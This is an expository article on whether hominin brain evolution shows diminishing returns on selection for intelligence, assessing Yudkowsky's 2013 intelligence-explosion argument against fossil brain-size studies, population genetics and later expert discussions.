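# Returns on cumulative selection pressure in the evolution of human intelligence

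## What did Yudkowsky argue from human evolution?

Over several million years, natural selection turned apes with brains about the size of a chimpanzee's into modern humans. The returns on cumulative selection pressure are how much thinking ability each further unit of selection added. If those gains shrank as brains improved, intelligence was becoming harder to improve. The question belongs to evolutionary biology, but much of the interest in it comes from a dispute about artificial intelligence. The central argument in that dispute appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

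Yudkowsky took his subject from the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky argues that whether this would happen depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself. He compares this to a nuclear pile, in which k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below one, grows if k is just above one, and explodes if k is well above one. Nobody knows the equivalent number for a self-improving AI. A sceptic can argue that most hard problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so that an AI putting an amount of work w into improving itself would gain only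 about log(w), and the process would soon fizzle out.

In 2013 no one could observe a machine redesigning itself at length, so Yudkowsky drew evidence from natural selection, which had improved minds for millions of years. He considers it a very inefficient designer because it works by random mutation and has no foresight. He reasons that if such a poor process got from ape to human without progress getting harder, then the difficulty of improving a mind probably does not rise steeply over that range, and researchers who could improve themselves ought to make rapid progress. His shortest version of the argument is a single comparison of time spans in the fossil record. In a footnote he calls this version "incredibly oversimplified" and refers the reader to section 3.6 of the paper.

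### Selection pressure and two kinds of return

Selection pressure on a trait is how strongly differences in that trait affect the number of surviving offspring. Yudkowsky points to the Price equation for the mathematics. In its simplest form, where offspring inherit the trait unchanged, it is Δz̄ = cov(w, z) / w̄, where z is the trait, w is the number of offspring, a bar marks an average over the population, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait in one generation. The average changes quickly when individuals differ widely in the trait and those differences correlate with reproductive success. Cumulative selection is this pressure added up over all the generations in which it acted, so a hundred generations of strong selection can equal a thousand generations of weak selection.

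The cognitive return on a genetic change is the improvement in how well an animal thinks, and the fitness return is any resulting increase in surviving offspring. Yudkowsky uses household lighting to show why the difference matters. A more efficient bulb gives more light for the same electricity, much as a better-organised brain gives more thought for the same food. If the rooms are already as bright as the household wants, it keeps the same brightness and pays a smaller bill. Similarly, if an animal already outwits every deer it hunts, extra cleverness catches no extra deer, so a more efficient brain design leads to a smaller brain. Cognitive returns can therefore be high while fitness returns are close to nothing. Yudkowsky's human example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who had an extraordinary mind but only one child.

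The progress of an AI rewriting its own code would depend on cognitive returns. Evolution is only indirect evidence about those returns, because selection acts on intelligence through its effect on the number of offspring.

### The intervals between three fossils

In Section 3.6, Yudkowsky compares the time between three stages of human evolution. *Australopithecus* was an early, small-brained hominin, a member of the human lineage after its split from the chimpanzee lineage (Yudkowsky uses the older word "hominid"). *Homo erectus* came later and had a larger brain, and *Homo sapiens* is the living species. Yudkowsky puts 3.2 million years between the first two and 1.8 million between the last two. If the later step had taken ten times as long as the earlier one, it would have lasted 32 million years. Even if it had taken only twice as long, it would have lasted 6.4 million.

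The comparison works only if the two steps were similar in size and selection on intelligence was similarly strong during both. Yudkowsky himself raises doubts about both conditions.

The mental distance from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* may not equal the distance from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, because the three are arbitrary markers in the fossil record. Perhaps ten times as much improvement took place in the earlier interval. Yudkowsky answers this objection informally. He cites throat shapes that bear on speech, preserved tools and campfires, and a graph of brain size against time, and judges that progress looks linear or "moderately superlinear" (steady or somewhat accelerating). He admits that he is not rigorous about the details, and that there is an "inferential distance" between brain size and the quality of the brain's workings. He offers no scale for comparing improvement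 across the two intervals, so this part of his argument rests on an overall impression of the record.

### What if selection grew stronger?

Yudkowsky concedes that selection on brains may have been much stronger in later hominins. If it was a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus* than before, he writes, the relatively short period of 1.8 million years since then might contain as much selection on brains as all the earlier history of multicellular life. A species can undergo only so much selection in total, but selection can shift from one trait to another, and he thinks it almost certainly shifted towards brains in hominins. Scorpions may well compete through traits such as armour, but as hominins did more with their brains, competition between them depended more on brains.

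Although the human brain's anatomy seems to be evidence against selection on that scale, Yudkowsky thinks intense selection could still have produced what looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, with a bigger prefrontal cortex but no wholly new organ. If gene variant B helps only animals that already carry variant A, B spreads little until A is common, and a variant C that depends on both has to wait longer still. Stronger selection shortens each wait and lets more unrelated improvements spread at the same time, but complex machinery still has to accumulate in sequence, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees.

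When the strength of selection varies, progress per year differs from progress per unit of selection. Write I for ability, t for time and S for cumulative selection; then dI/dS = (dI/dt) / (dS/dt). The paper does not give this formula, but it can be applied to the paper's figures. If the two steps were equal in size, ability rose about 1.8 times as fast per year in the later interval (3.2 divided by 1.8). Returns per unit of selection would then be constant if average selection pressure also rose 1.8-fold, and diminishing if it rose more.

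Yudkowsky accepts the direction of this correction. He expects the curve of returns on selection to lie below the curve of returns on time, and he says that the mild acceleration in brain size fits "strictly linear returns" under rising pressure. He also declines to conclude that intelligence became easier to improve as it rose. But he allows for a rise in pressure of less than twofold, after considering a thousandfold one, and the time spans cannot rule out a larger rise. To rule that out, he turns to genetics. A mutation with a very small advantage seldom spreads, so each improvement that did spread must have brought a reasonably large advantage. He sees one possible exception in runaway sexual selection, where everybody competes for the mate who seems even slightly cleverer, so a small gain in thinking could lead to many more offspring. He still concludes that finding diminishing returns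 in the history of brain sizes and the gap between humans and chimpanzees takes "a baroque interpretation" of the evidence.

Yudkowsky's argument does not need selection pressure to have been constant, only that it did not rise much faster than ability did. Some of his wording could lead readers to think otherwise. He wrote of constant pressure on the hominin line in 2008, when he and the economist Robin Hanson debated the same questions online, and the summary in the 2013 paper still has the phrase "steady pressure". The summary also describes the character of evolution as essentially constant, but this refers to the mechanism, meaning that no innovation as fundamental as sexual reproduction appeared in the period. Section 3.6 drops the assumption of constant intensity, and in announcing the paper Yudkowsky described selection pressures as "probably increasing".

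### Why is there only one dominant species?

Yudkowsky also argues that if returns had diminished strongly, humans should have close competitors, because a leading species would slow down and the species behind it would close the gap. For example, if full grammar had required far more selection than protolanguage (stringing words together without grammar), hominins would have taken a very long time to evolve grammar, and chimpanzees should have reached protolanguage in that time. He contrasts intelligence, in which one species is far ahead, with poison. Millions of species are poisonous, but none has taken over by having far better poison than its nearest rival.

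For most of its existence, however, *Homo sapiens* shared the planet with other kinds of human. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, Denisovans farther east, and the small-brained *Homo floresiensis* on an Indonesian island. The last Neanderthals disappeared only about 40,000 years ago, and Yudkowsky notes that their brains may have been larger than those of modern humans. The world of 60,000 years ago was closer to his field of near-equals than today's is.

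That does not show that returns diminished, because Neanderthals and modern humans inherited most of their abilities from a recent common ancestor, and Neanderthals had not caught up from far behind. Chimpanzees are a better test, and they did not catch up. The lost hominins do show that a species can have only recently become the only highly intelligent one, for reasons that have little to do with the returns on selection. Species that live in the same way compete for the same food and territory, and a modest lead may be enough for one of them to displace or absorb the rest. Poison is a poor comparison here because a toad's poison does not deprive a snake of food or territory.

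Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related point in a 2021 online discussion with Yudkowsky about AI progress. He thought it quite likely that elephants would have given rise to a much smarter elephant within perhaps 100 million years, and dinosaurs to a smarter dinosaur within hundreds of millions. He said these lines were "just cut off by the fastest lines getting there first". If Christiano is right, we should expect to find one dominant species soon after any species reaches the human level, whatever the shape of the curve.

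The test also assumes that less intelligent species were under comparable selection for intelligence. If chimpanzees gained few offspring from being cleverer, they would not have caught up even if cognitive returns to hominins were falling. Yudkowsky concedes in section 3.6 that selection on brains probably intensified in hominins.

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued against the claim that the step from chimpanzee to human was mainly a matter of brain size. His objection also applies to the idea that intelligence was simply worth less to other animals. A given amount of brain takes a smaller share of the food of an elephant or a large dinosaur than of a human's, so he thought it would be odd if none of these species had stood to gain as much from a little more intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who took part in the same discussion, had looked in his paper for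 a calculation of how quickly brains should have grown if size were the main factor, but had found only qualitative statements. She thought it very plausible that general intelligence was not especially important for fitness and that selection for it had been weak to moderate.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI, offered a rough estimate in a discussion with Yudkowsky. He started from claimed correlations between IQ and success at work of 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, about 0.4 for low-complexity jobs and about 0.2 for simple repetitive labour. Animals that graze or lack hands presumably have even less use for intelligence. If the correlation for orcas or elephants were 0.1 or 0.05, he suggested, their fitness return from intelligence would be 4 to 10 times lower. This is a guess, since nobody has measured the correlation in elephants, and success in a human job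 is not the same as having surviving offspring.

Even if the guess is right, it does not fully answer Yudkowsky. Shulman pointed out that an elephant has about 40 times the mass of a human and an orca more than 60 times. Energy use grows more slowly than mass, roughly as its two-thirds or three-quarters power, so these animals' energy budgets would be about 12 to 22 times a human's. The share of the energy budget that a given brain uses therefore falls by more than its assumed benefit does. Shulman said he had once shared Yudkowsky's worry, had looked into explanations of this kind, and still found them "not fully satisfying".

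In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman gave a fuller account that depends less on that one ratio. Many animals die too young to benefit from a large brain and a long childhood. A small mammal with an even chance of dying every three months has about one chance in a thousand of living for 30 months, so whatever it might learn in that time is of almost no use to it. Whales live long but have no hands. Some monkeys and apes use tools but do not actively teach one another, and their groups easily lose techniques. Hominins began to accumulate skills faster than they lost them. Language and technology then made a larger brain more useful, the larger brain made further learning possible, and the extra food from better techniques helped to feed it. With this feedback, one species can pull far ahead because intelligence brings it more and more offspring, even while each unit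 of selection produces a smaller gain in thinking.

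## Did hominin brains grow faster over time, and does that measure intelligence?

Yudkowsky's impression that hominin progress was steady or somewhat accelerating rests partly on a graph of brain size against time in a 2004 popular book by the neurobiologist William Calvin. Researchers have since fitted statistical models to collections of more than 200 skulls, using the volume of the braincase (endocranial volume) because brains do not fossilise. They agree that this volume roughly tripled in about three million years, and none of them reports that growth slowed as brains got bigger, apart from a decline near the present. They disagree about whether growth was gradual and whether it accelerated.

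### Acceleration or steps?

The case for acceleration is strongest for brain size relative to body size. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, used data on more than 200 living primate species to predict each hominin's brain size from its body mass and its place on the family tree. Brains were 59% larger than predicted in *Australopithecus afarensis*, 121% larger in *Homo erectus* and 238% larger in humans. The human brain averages 1,478 ml in the study's data, compared with a prediction of 438 ml.

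They then fitted four models to these excesses and compared them by AICc, a score on which lower is better. Accelerating growth scored −23.38, acceleration in no particular direction −21.93, steady growth −17.56 and random drift −14.58. Accelerating growth clearly fitted better than steady growth, but the comparison uses average values for only nine hominin species.

Such averages hide any change within a species. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 individual skulls, repeating the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible family trees to allow for uncertain dates, body masses and species labels. They found that relative brain size rose with time within species, with no separate time trend between species. The rise was shallow in *Australopithecus africanus*, steeper in later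 species such as *Homo heidelbergensis*, and steepest in Neanderthals. However, their model of acceleration fitted less well than one that gave each species its own slope. They treat the two models as complementary.

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found that hominin brains grew in bursts rather than steadily. He merged fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 specimens, grouped them into bins of 100,000 years, and compared how much brain size changed over short and long intervals. The change grows in proportion to the interval under a steady trend, with the square root of the interval under random wandering, and hardly at all in stasis. He found little net change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth from 2.0 to 1.5 million, little change from 1.5 to 0.7 million, and growth from then until about 10,000 years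 ago. The boundaries between these periods are imprecise, and he found no simple explanation for them in the climate or the archaeology.

Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, also describe long pauses, though without a statistical model. They trace an increase from about 350 ml in the earliest hominins to an average of 1,499 ml in late Stone Age *Homo sapiens*. They find no consistent growth in African skulls from about 2 million to 900,000 years ago, then a jump to 1,227 ml with *Homo heidelbergensis*. They argue that most increases came with the arrival of new species, which is nearly the opposite of what Püschel and colleagues found.

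### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because Gingerich and Tattersall's group use absolute volume, while the other two teams correct for body mass. In Miller and colleagues' data, female body mass rises from 30 kg in *A. afarensis* to 57 kg in *H. erectus* and is still 57 kg in *H. sapiens*. The correction therefore discounts much of the early growth and none of the later growth, which makes the later growth look faster. The results also depend on the baseline. Miller and colleagues found that every hominin's brain was at least 51% larger than expected, but *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) places the australopithecines on an ordinary primate line, with a steep upturn only when *Homo* appeared about 2.5 million years ago.

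The size of the time bins matters just as much. When Gingerich used 50,000-year bins, his two growth phases became indistinguishable from random change. With 200,000-year bins, growth remained and the pauses looked random. Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, a review of explanations of human evolution, argue that a weak but persistent trend should behave this way. If the average step is small compared with the variation between steps, the series looks like noise over short intervals and a trend over long ones. They conclude that growth had a real direction over roughly the past two million years, with pauses and reversals.

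The pattern of brain growth also depends on how fossils are assigned to species. The oldest *H. erectus* skulls from Java average 917 ml, and the much younger ones from Ngandong average 1,148 ml. This difference is evidence of growth within one species if all the skulls are *H. erectus*, but of a jump between species if the Ngandong people were a separate one. It can also be unclear whether a particular specimen belongs to a species. *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers* (2026) gives a range of 391 to 568 ml for adult *A. africanus*, but questions whether one large-brained specimen belongs with the Taung child, the skull that defines the species. Gingerich avoids the problem by not assigning fossils to species. Du and colleagues, whose work Ben-Dor and Barkai discuss, tried both finer and coarser classifications and attributed 64% to 88% of the increase to change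 within lineages. That favours the view of Püschel's group over Tattersall's, but species replacement could still explain some of the increase.

At a coarse scale, the later analyses support Yudkowsky's reading of the graph. The pauses are a bigger problem for his comparison of time spans. If brains hardly grew for more than a million years before 2.0 million years ago, selection may not have favoured larger brains in that period. His first interval could then be long because selection on brains was weak, rather than because early improvements were hard.

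### What would "linear" mean?

Two increases in brain size can be equal on one measure and unequal on another. The comparison below uses species averages from Miller and colleagues.

| Measure | *A. afarensis* to *H. erectus* | *H. erectus* to *H. sapiens* |
|---|---|---|
| Added volume | 511 ml | 509 ml |
| Volume multiplied by | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Volume relative to prediction from body mass and ancestry multiplied by | 1.4 | 1.5 |

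The steps are almost identical in millilitres, the earlier one is larger in proportion, and the later one is slightly larger after correcting for body mass. Comparisons of growth rates also depend on the measure. Gingerich's line through the whole series is straight on a logarithmic scale, which means constant growth of about 52% per million years. It rises from about 370 ml at 3.2 million years ago to 730 ml at the halfway point and 1,410 ml today, so the second half added nearly twice as many millilitres as the first.

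There are sensible reasons to prefer one scale for brain tissue, but intelligence has no natural unit that applies across species. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, so it can't measure the distance between *Australopithecus* and *H. erectus*. In the 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano extrapolated from the effect of brain size within humans and put chimpanzees about four standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky replied that people with such scores may mostly have damaged brains rather than scaled-down ones, which would make them a poor comparison. Without an agreed unit, rescaling the vertical axis can straighten or bend any steadily rising curve, so a claim of "linear returns" is definite only once someone defines an equal step in ability.

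### What does it mean that brains grew at all?

Yudkowsky has another argument, in section 3.1 of his paper, that does not depend on the shape of the curve. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. In a species near evolutionary equilibrium, a little extra energy should produce the same gain in offspring whether it goes to the brain or to the immune system, because otherwise selection would shift energy to the better use. Now suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy. As in the light bulb example, the brain should then shrink if extra thinking brings hardly any extra offspring, or if extra neurons bring hardly any extra thinking.

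He illustrates the case of neurons with meals that each need a hot dog and a bun. Every bun takes one unit of work, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on. Nine meals therefore take 45 + 9 = 54 units. Free buns would save nine units, but the tenth hot dog takes ten. In the same way, making one part of the brain more efficient may bring no growth if another part scales badly.

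By his figure, hominin brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He infers that better neural algorithms, or ways of processing information, raised the fitness return on additional brain tissue. Economists call the equivalent effect the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more light that their total spending on it rises.

A simple model, which is not in his paper, shows when more efficient algorithms favour a bigger brain. Let thinking ability be C = A·f(N), where N is the amount of brain tissue and A is the efficiency of its algorithms. Let W(C) be the fitness benefit of thinking ability, and let each unit of tissue reduce fitness by c. Selection favours more tissue as long as A·f′(N)·W′(C) is greater than c. Raising A increases the left-hand side only if W′(C), the benefit of a little more thinking ability, falls by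 less than 1% for each 1% rise in C. If fitness grows as the logarithm of C, the fall in W′(C) cancels the rise in A, and the brain stays the same size. If fitness grows as the square root of C, the brain gets bigger, even though each further increase in C adds less fitness.

If better algorithms drove the growth in hominin brain size, then fitness returns did not diminish sharply, which is all Yudkowsky claims, but they may still have diminished mildly. The growth also does not show how much selection each improvement in A required, and his wider argument depends on that. Nor does it prove that algorithms improved, since food that was easier to get, or a way of life in which thinking was more useful, would also have favoured a larger brain.

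Because brains grew about fourfold rather than a hundredfold, he also concludes that large gains in thinking did not need exponentially more tissue. This counts against the view that an AI would need exponentially more hardware for each equal gain.

The Jevons reasoning also applies when brains shrink. Tattersall and colleagues report that average brain volume fell from 1,499 ml in late Stone Age *H. sapiens* to 1,330 ml today, a drop of about 11%. They suggest that symbolic thought, which they link to language, produced better results with less tissue and made the largest brains a waste of energy. In a footnote, Yudkowsky allows for a recent decline of this kind. He writes that it would mean the returns on thinking or on extra brain tissue had levelled off, not that people had become less intelligent. The timing is a problem for Tattersall's explanation, though, because he and his co-authors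 date symbolic thought to about 100,000 years ago, whereas *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) cites data that put the shrinkage within the last 10,000 years.

### How good a measure is brain size?

Two small-brained hominins lived surprisingly recently. *Homo floresiensis* had a brain of about 430 ml, close to a chimpanzee's, but Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, credits it with sophisticated tools. *Homo naledi*, which lived about 300,000 years ago, had a brain of 465 to 610 ml. Gingerich leaves both out because they are outside the line that led to modern humans. That is reasonable for tracing one line, but it removes the clearest cases of hominins keeping small brains.

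Comparisons across other animals also cast doubt on brain size as a measure of intelligence. Mahon points out that gorillas and oxen both have brains of around 500 g, while crows and their relatives show sophisticated behaviour with brains of 6 to 15 g. Correcting for body size does not solve the problem. Capuchin monkeys score 2.4 to 4.8 on the encephalization quotient, the ratio of actual to expected brain size, while gorillas and chimpanzees score 1.5 to 3, although researchers often consider those apes more capable. Miller and colleagues themselves cite evidence that absolute brain volume predicts primates' abilities better than measures that account for body mass. Relative brain size, the measure with the best evidence of acceleration, may therefore be a poorer guide to intelligence than absolute size.

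Among living people, Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and measures of cognitive ability at 0.3 to 0.4. Volume therefore statistically accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in ability, and some of that may reflect childhood nutrition or disease. He also cited a genetic correlation of 0.24, which suggests that most genetic influence on ability works through something other than volume. The correlation is too weak for volume to serve as a measure of intelligence, though a correlation within one species does not show how a threefold difference in volume between species would affect intelligence.

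Tools are more direct evidence of behaviour, and they do not follow brain size closely. Tattersall and colleagues note that australopiths began making stone tools although their brains did not grow then or afterwards. According to Ben-Dor and Barkai, the number of separate steps in making a tool stayed nearly flat until about 600,000 years ago, all through Gingerich's first phase of brain growth. Calvin, whose graph Yudkowsky used, made the same distinction in Live Science's *Big Brains Not Always Better*: "brain size grew gradually, but cleverness took steps". Tools are an imperfect measure of intelligence too, since a clever animal may have no teacher or no use for a more complicated tool.

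### Algorithms or size?

In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are "almost certainly algorithmic". He reasoned that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner.

Gingerich's figures support the idea that hominin brains could have grown much faster than they did. The total increase in his series is about 13 standard deviations. After binning and smoothing, he infers a typical change of 0.003 standard deviations per generation. If every change had gone in the same direction, the whole increase would have taken roughly 4,000 generations, or 100,000 years. It took more than three million years. A lack of better algorithms could explain the slower growth, but so could the energy a large brain needs, difficult births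 or weak selection.

Christiano took the other side in the 2021 discussion. He guessed that the step from chimpanzee to human came mainly from larger brains with more neurons, and that chimpanzees were already far ahead of most animals, though he accepted that some algorithmic improvements might go along with size. Yudkowsky replied that, compared with dinosaurs and elephants, hominins must have had better algorithms to get so much more from each additional synapse, but that "95% of this stuff" should already have been present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. When Cotra asked about a major algorithmic innovation after that ancestor, Yudkowsky said his model did not require one in the same way.

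In the follow-up discussion, Cotra restated Yudkowsky's position as a claim that some innovation between dinosaurs and a later primate or bird had let those brains scale better, not that a giant innovation separated chimpanzees from humans. Yudkowsky did not address this in his next reply. His own words support most of her summary, but they do not show him retreating from the 2013 view. He had also said that he expected "a lot of alleles affecting brain circuitry" to have reached fixation while hominin brains were expanding, and that human abilities were "not just scaled-up chimpstuff". He was more confident about the earlier algorithms than the later ones.

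Shulman suggested that the earlier innovation might have been a denser packing of neurons rather than an algorithm. He cited the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts, in which brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.6 in rodents but only about 1.1 in primates. A tenfold increase in neurons therefore requires a brain about 40 times heavier in a rodent and about 13 times heavier in a primate. Denser packing also shortens the distance that signals travel. The difference in packing helps explain why elephants are not more intelligent than humans. An elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which may control the trunk. The human cerebral cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's, in half the mass.

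The proportions of the human brain also fit a scaled-up primate fairly well. Mahon reports recent work showing that the human frontal cortex is about as large as expected for a great ape with a human-sized brain, and Miller and colleagues found that the neocortex is not exceptionally large relative to the rest of the brain. These findings contrast with Yudkowsky's 2021 point that the prefrontal cortex expanded twice as fast as the rest of the brain. Neither finding rules out important changes in wiring that left the proportions unchanged.

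How much the fossils can contribute to Yudkowsky's case depends on whether hominin thinking improved mainly through more neurons or through better algorithms. If it was mainly neurons, brain volume is a reasonable guide to how thinking improved, but his account of what improved is wrong. If he is right that it was mainly algorithms, most of the improvement took place in circuits that left no fossils, and a smooth curve of brain size is weak evidence that thinking improved smoothly.

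## Could the returns to selection have been falling unseen?

Even a perfect record of hominin intelligence would show only how fast it rose, but the returns on selection also depend on how strong selection was at each stage. A toy model illustrates the problem, though it isn't meant to describe real hominins. Suppose intelligence I is proportional to S^a, where S is cumulative selection. Returns are constant if a = 1 and diminishing if a < 1. Suppose also that selection pressure is proportional to t^m, where t is time. Pressure is constant if m = 0 and rises linearly if m = 1. S is then proportional to t^(m+1), so I is proportional to t^(a(m+1)).

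With constant pressure and constant returns, the exponent is 1 and intelligence rises in a straight line. With linearly rising pressure and a = 1/2, the exponent is 1/2 × 2 = 1, so intelligence rises in the same straight line even though each doubling takes four times as much cumulative selection. An accelerating record is also ambiguous, since an exponent of 1.5 could come from constant pressure and increasing returns (a = 1.5) or from linearly rising pressure and diminishing returns (a = 0.75). The record determines only the product a(m+1), so a remains unknown without separate evidence about the pressure.

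Researchers have explained the same curve with different assumptions about selection pressure. Yudkowsky attributes the apparent acceleration in brain size to rising pressure. Fialkowski (2013), in *Lack of water and endurance running could have caused the exponential growth*, derives exponential growth from constant pressure. In his scenario, hominins chase prey around a single water source and die if they run too far from it. Larger-brained hunters succeed sooner, so the same percentage of the smallest-brained die in every generation, however large the average brain has become. The scenario is speculative but consistent with the curve.

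### Why weak mutations seldom spread

Yudkowsky looks for the missing evidence in population genetics. Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers a fitness of 1 + s, where the population average is 1. Its chance of reaching fixation, meaning every member eventually carries it, is about 2s. If it does become fixed, that takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. The table applies both formulas to his example of 500,000 individuals, with 25 years to a generation.

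| Advantage s | Chance of fixation | Generations to fixation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 220,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million |

Multiplying s by the number of generations gives 2 ln(N), or about 26, in every row. By this measure, each successful mutation uses the same amount of cumulative selection, whatever its advantage. The cognitive return on selection then depends only on how much thinking ability each successful mutation adds.

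Yudkowsky argues that the return on each mutation cannot have fallen far, because later mutations would then seldom have spread and there would have been little evolution. He concludes that three things cannot all be true: hominins underwent a great deal of selection on brains, humans are only slightly cleverer than chimpanzees, and the return on each mutation fell steeply. Evidence of intense selection should therefore make us think that humans are much cleverer than chimpanzees.

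His argument depends on the fossils as well as the formulas, because the formulas alone don't rule out a large fall in the advantage each mutation gives. A mutation with a hundredth of the original advantage can still spread within the hominin period, as the last row shows. But if every advantage shrank that much, a hundred times fewer mutations would succeed, and each would take a hundred times longer to spread. Brain growth should then have slowed visibly, and the fossils show no such slowdown before the recent decline.

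A growing population could in principle hide falling returns by supplying more mutations. The palaeoanthropologist Hawks explains in *Our new paper on why human evolution accelerated* that the number of new mutations rises in proportion to population size. If useful mutations became ten times rarer as brains improved, a population ten times larger would produce as many as before. But the rapid population growth he describes happened in roughly the last 50,000 years, too late to have masked falling returns during most of the brain's expansion.

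Yudkowsky points out that complex adaptations have to evolve in sequence, and the spreading times also limit how long that sequence can be. At 875 generations a step, a single chain could have no more than about 340 steps in 300,000 generations, even if each new mutation appeared as soon as the previous one had spread.

The same limit makes the returns on selection harder to interpret. Selection on brains could have intensified mainly by acting on more independent variants at once. Cumulative selection would then have risen without lengthening any chain, so each unit of selection would have produced less complex machinery. The returns would have fallen because of how selection works, even if better minds were no harder to improve.

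### Fitness gains can hide smaller cognitive gains

The value s in these formulas is a fitness return. It equals the thinking ability that a mutation adds, multiplied by the fitness gained per unit of ability. Suppose an early mutation adds 3 units of ability when each unit raises fitness by 1%, and a later mutation adds only 1 unit when each unit raises fitness by 3%. Both mutations have an advantage of 3%, so both have a 6% chance of fixation and a spreading time of 875 generations. The cognitive return has fallen by two-thirds, but the fall can't be detected from the genetics.

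Yudkowsky accepts this possibility as a limited exception, in the case of runaway sexual selection. To whatever extent that happened, he says, we should lower our estimate of how useful the resulting ability would be for a task such as protein folding, where being only slightly better brings no outsized reward.

A fall in cognitive returns could have been hidden if each unit of ability was becoming more valuable, and the conditions for this may have been common. When competition for status, allies or food rewards whoever is slightly ahead, a small lead keeps its value however clever the rivals become. Culture can also raise the value of thinking, because a good learner can gain more from a group that has accumulated more techniques. Yudkowsky thinks that competition between hominins increasingly depended on brains. If so, each unit of ability was probably becoming more valuable.

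The size of the fall that could be hidden depends on how much the value of thinking rose, which nobody has measured. Shulman guesses that intelligence brings elephants and orcas 4 to 10 times less fitness than it brings humans, so the rise could have been considerable. The two changes would not have had to match exactly, since the fossil record is too rough to distinguish a steady advantage from one that drifted up or down modestly. Still, hiding a thousandfold fall in cognitive returns would require an enormous rise in the value of thinking, so Yudkowsky's argument counts against the most extreme versions of diminishing returns.

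### Selection on variants that already exist

The 2s formula applies to a mutation that starts as a single copy, which can easily vanish by chance. A variant that many people already carry is much less likely to be lost. Under the geneticist Motoo Kimura's standard formula, a variant with starting frequency p has a fixation chance of about 1 − e^(−4Nsp) when 4Ns is large. With N = 10,000 and an advantage of 0.1%, a variant that starts at 10% has a 98% chance of fixation, compared with 0.2% for a single new copy.

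A trait can also change without any variant reaching fixation. Animal breeders predict the change with the equation R = h²D. D is how far the average of the parents, weighted by their number of offspring, exceeds the population average. The heritability h² is the share of the variation that offspring predictably inherit, and R is the change in the average in the next generation. If the parents are 2 units above average and the heritability is 0.5, the offspring are 1 unit above the old average. Hundreds of variants may each have become slightly more common, even if each one's advantage was so small that a new mutation with the same advantage would have had little chance of reaching fixation.

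Humans seem to have usually adapted this way in recent times. Schrider and Kern (2017), in *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome*, used machine learning to look for traces of selection in six human populations. They attribute the vast majority of recent adaptation to mutations that were already present when selection began to favour them.

Brain growth was also slow enough to need very little selection on average. Hawks calls such gradual growth a puzzle, because directional selection would have to be very weak to take so long. Gingerich's fossil series shows an increase of about 13 standard deviations over 3.2 million years, or 128,000 generations, which is roughly 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, parents' brains would have needed to exceed the average by only 0.0002 standard deviations. This is a net figure, so selection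 for larger brains could have been much stronger if it came in bursts or if the disadvantages of a large brain mostly cancelled it.

Existing variation does not remove Yudkowsky's hurdle altogether. Over millions of years selection uses up variants, and the new ones that replace them begin as single copies. According to *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* (Matheson, Hernández and colleagues, 2025), each person is born with an average of 2 to 10 new harmful mutations, and two people typically differ in fitness by 15% to 40%. A mutation with a 3% advantage has to spread amid these much larger differences. Some beneficial mutations also only make up for slightly harmful ones that have become fixed, so the same amount of cumulative selection does not always produce the same amount of progress.

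### Two models of brain expansion

Two mathematical models show how the value of thinking, or its connection to reproduction, could have changed as brains grew. *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) models males who compete for mates using strategies that they invent or learn from others. Genes control how easily a male learns and how many strategies his brain can hold. Both abilities reduce his chance of surviving to adulthood. His chance of winning a contest depends on how far his strategies outdo his rival's. In the standard runs, a male who wins every contest fertilises ten females.

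The simulated populations of 50 to 150 individuals start with neither ability. For roughly 5,000 to 25,000 generations almost nothing happens, because each ability is harmful without the other and selection removes it. Then, by chance, both persist together long enough for some males to learn useful strategies, and both abilities rise quickly. Within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations, the brain's capacity reaches the maximum the model allows, and the harm to survival stops learning ability from rising further.

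In this model, all genes for a given ability have equal effects. Genetic changes stay equally productive as brains improve, yet the curve is first flat, then steep, then flat again. The start of the steep phase depends mainly on population size and the number of genes involved. The shape of a growth curve can therefore provide very little evidence about cognitive returns.

However, the model fits the fossil record poorly. Gavrilets and Vose set out to explain growth over "a couple hundred thousand years", and their whole process takes 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or about 250,000 to 500,000 years, whereas hominin brains grew over some three million years. Gavrilets and Vose present the model as a test of whether the mechanism is plausible, and warn against applying it directly to human history.

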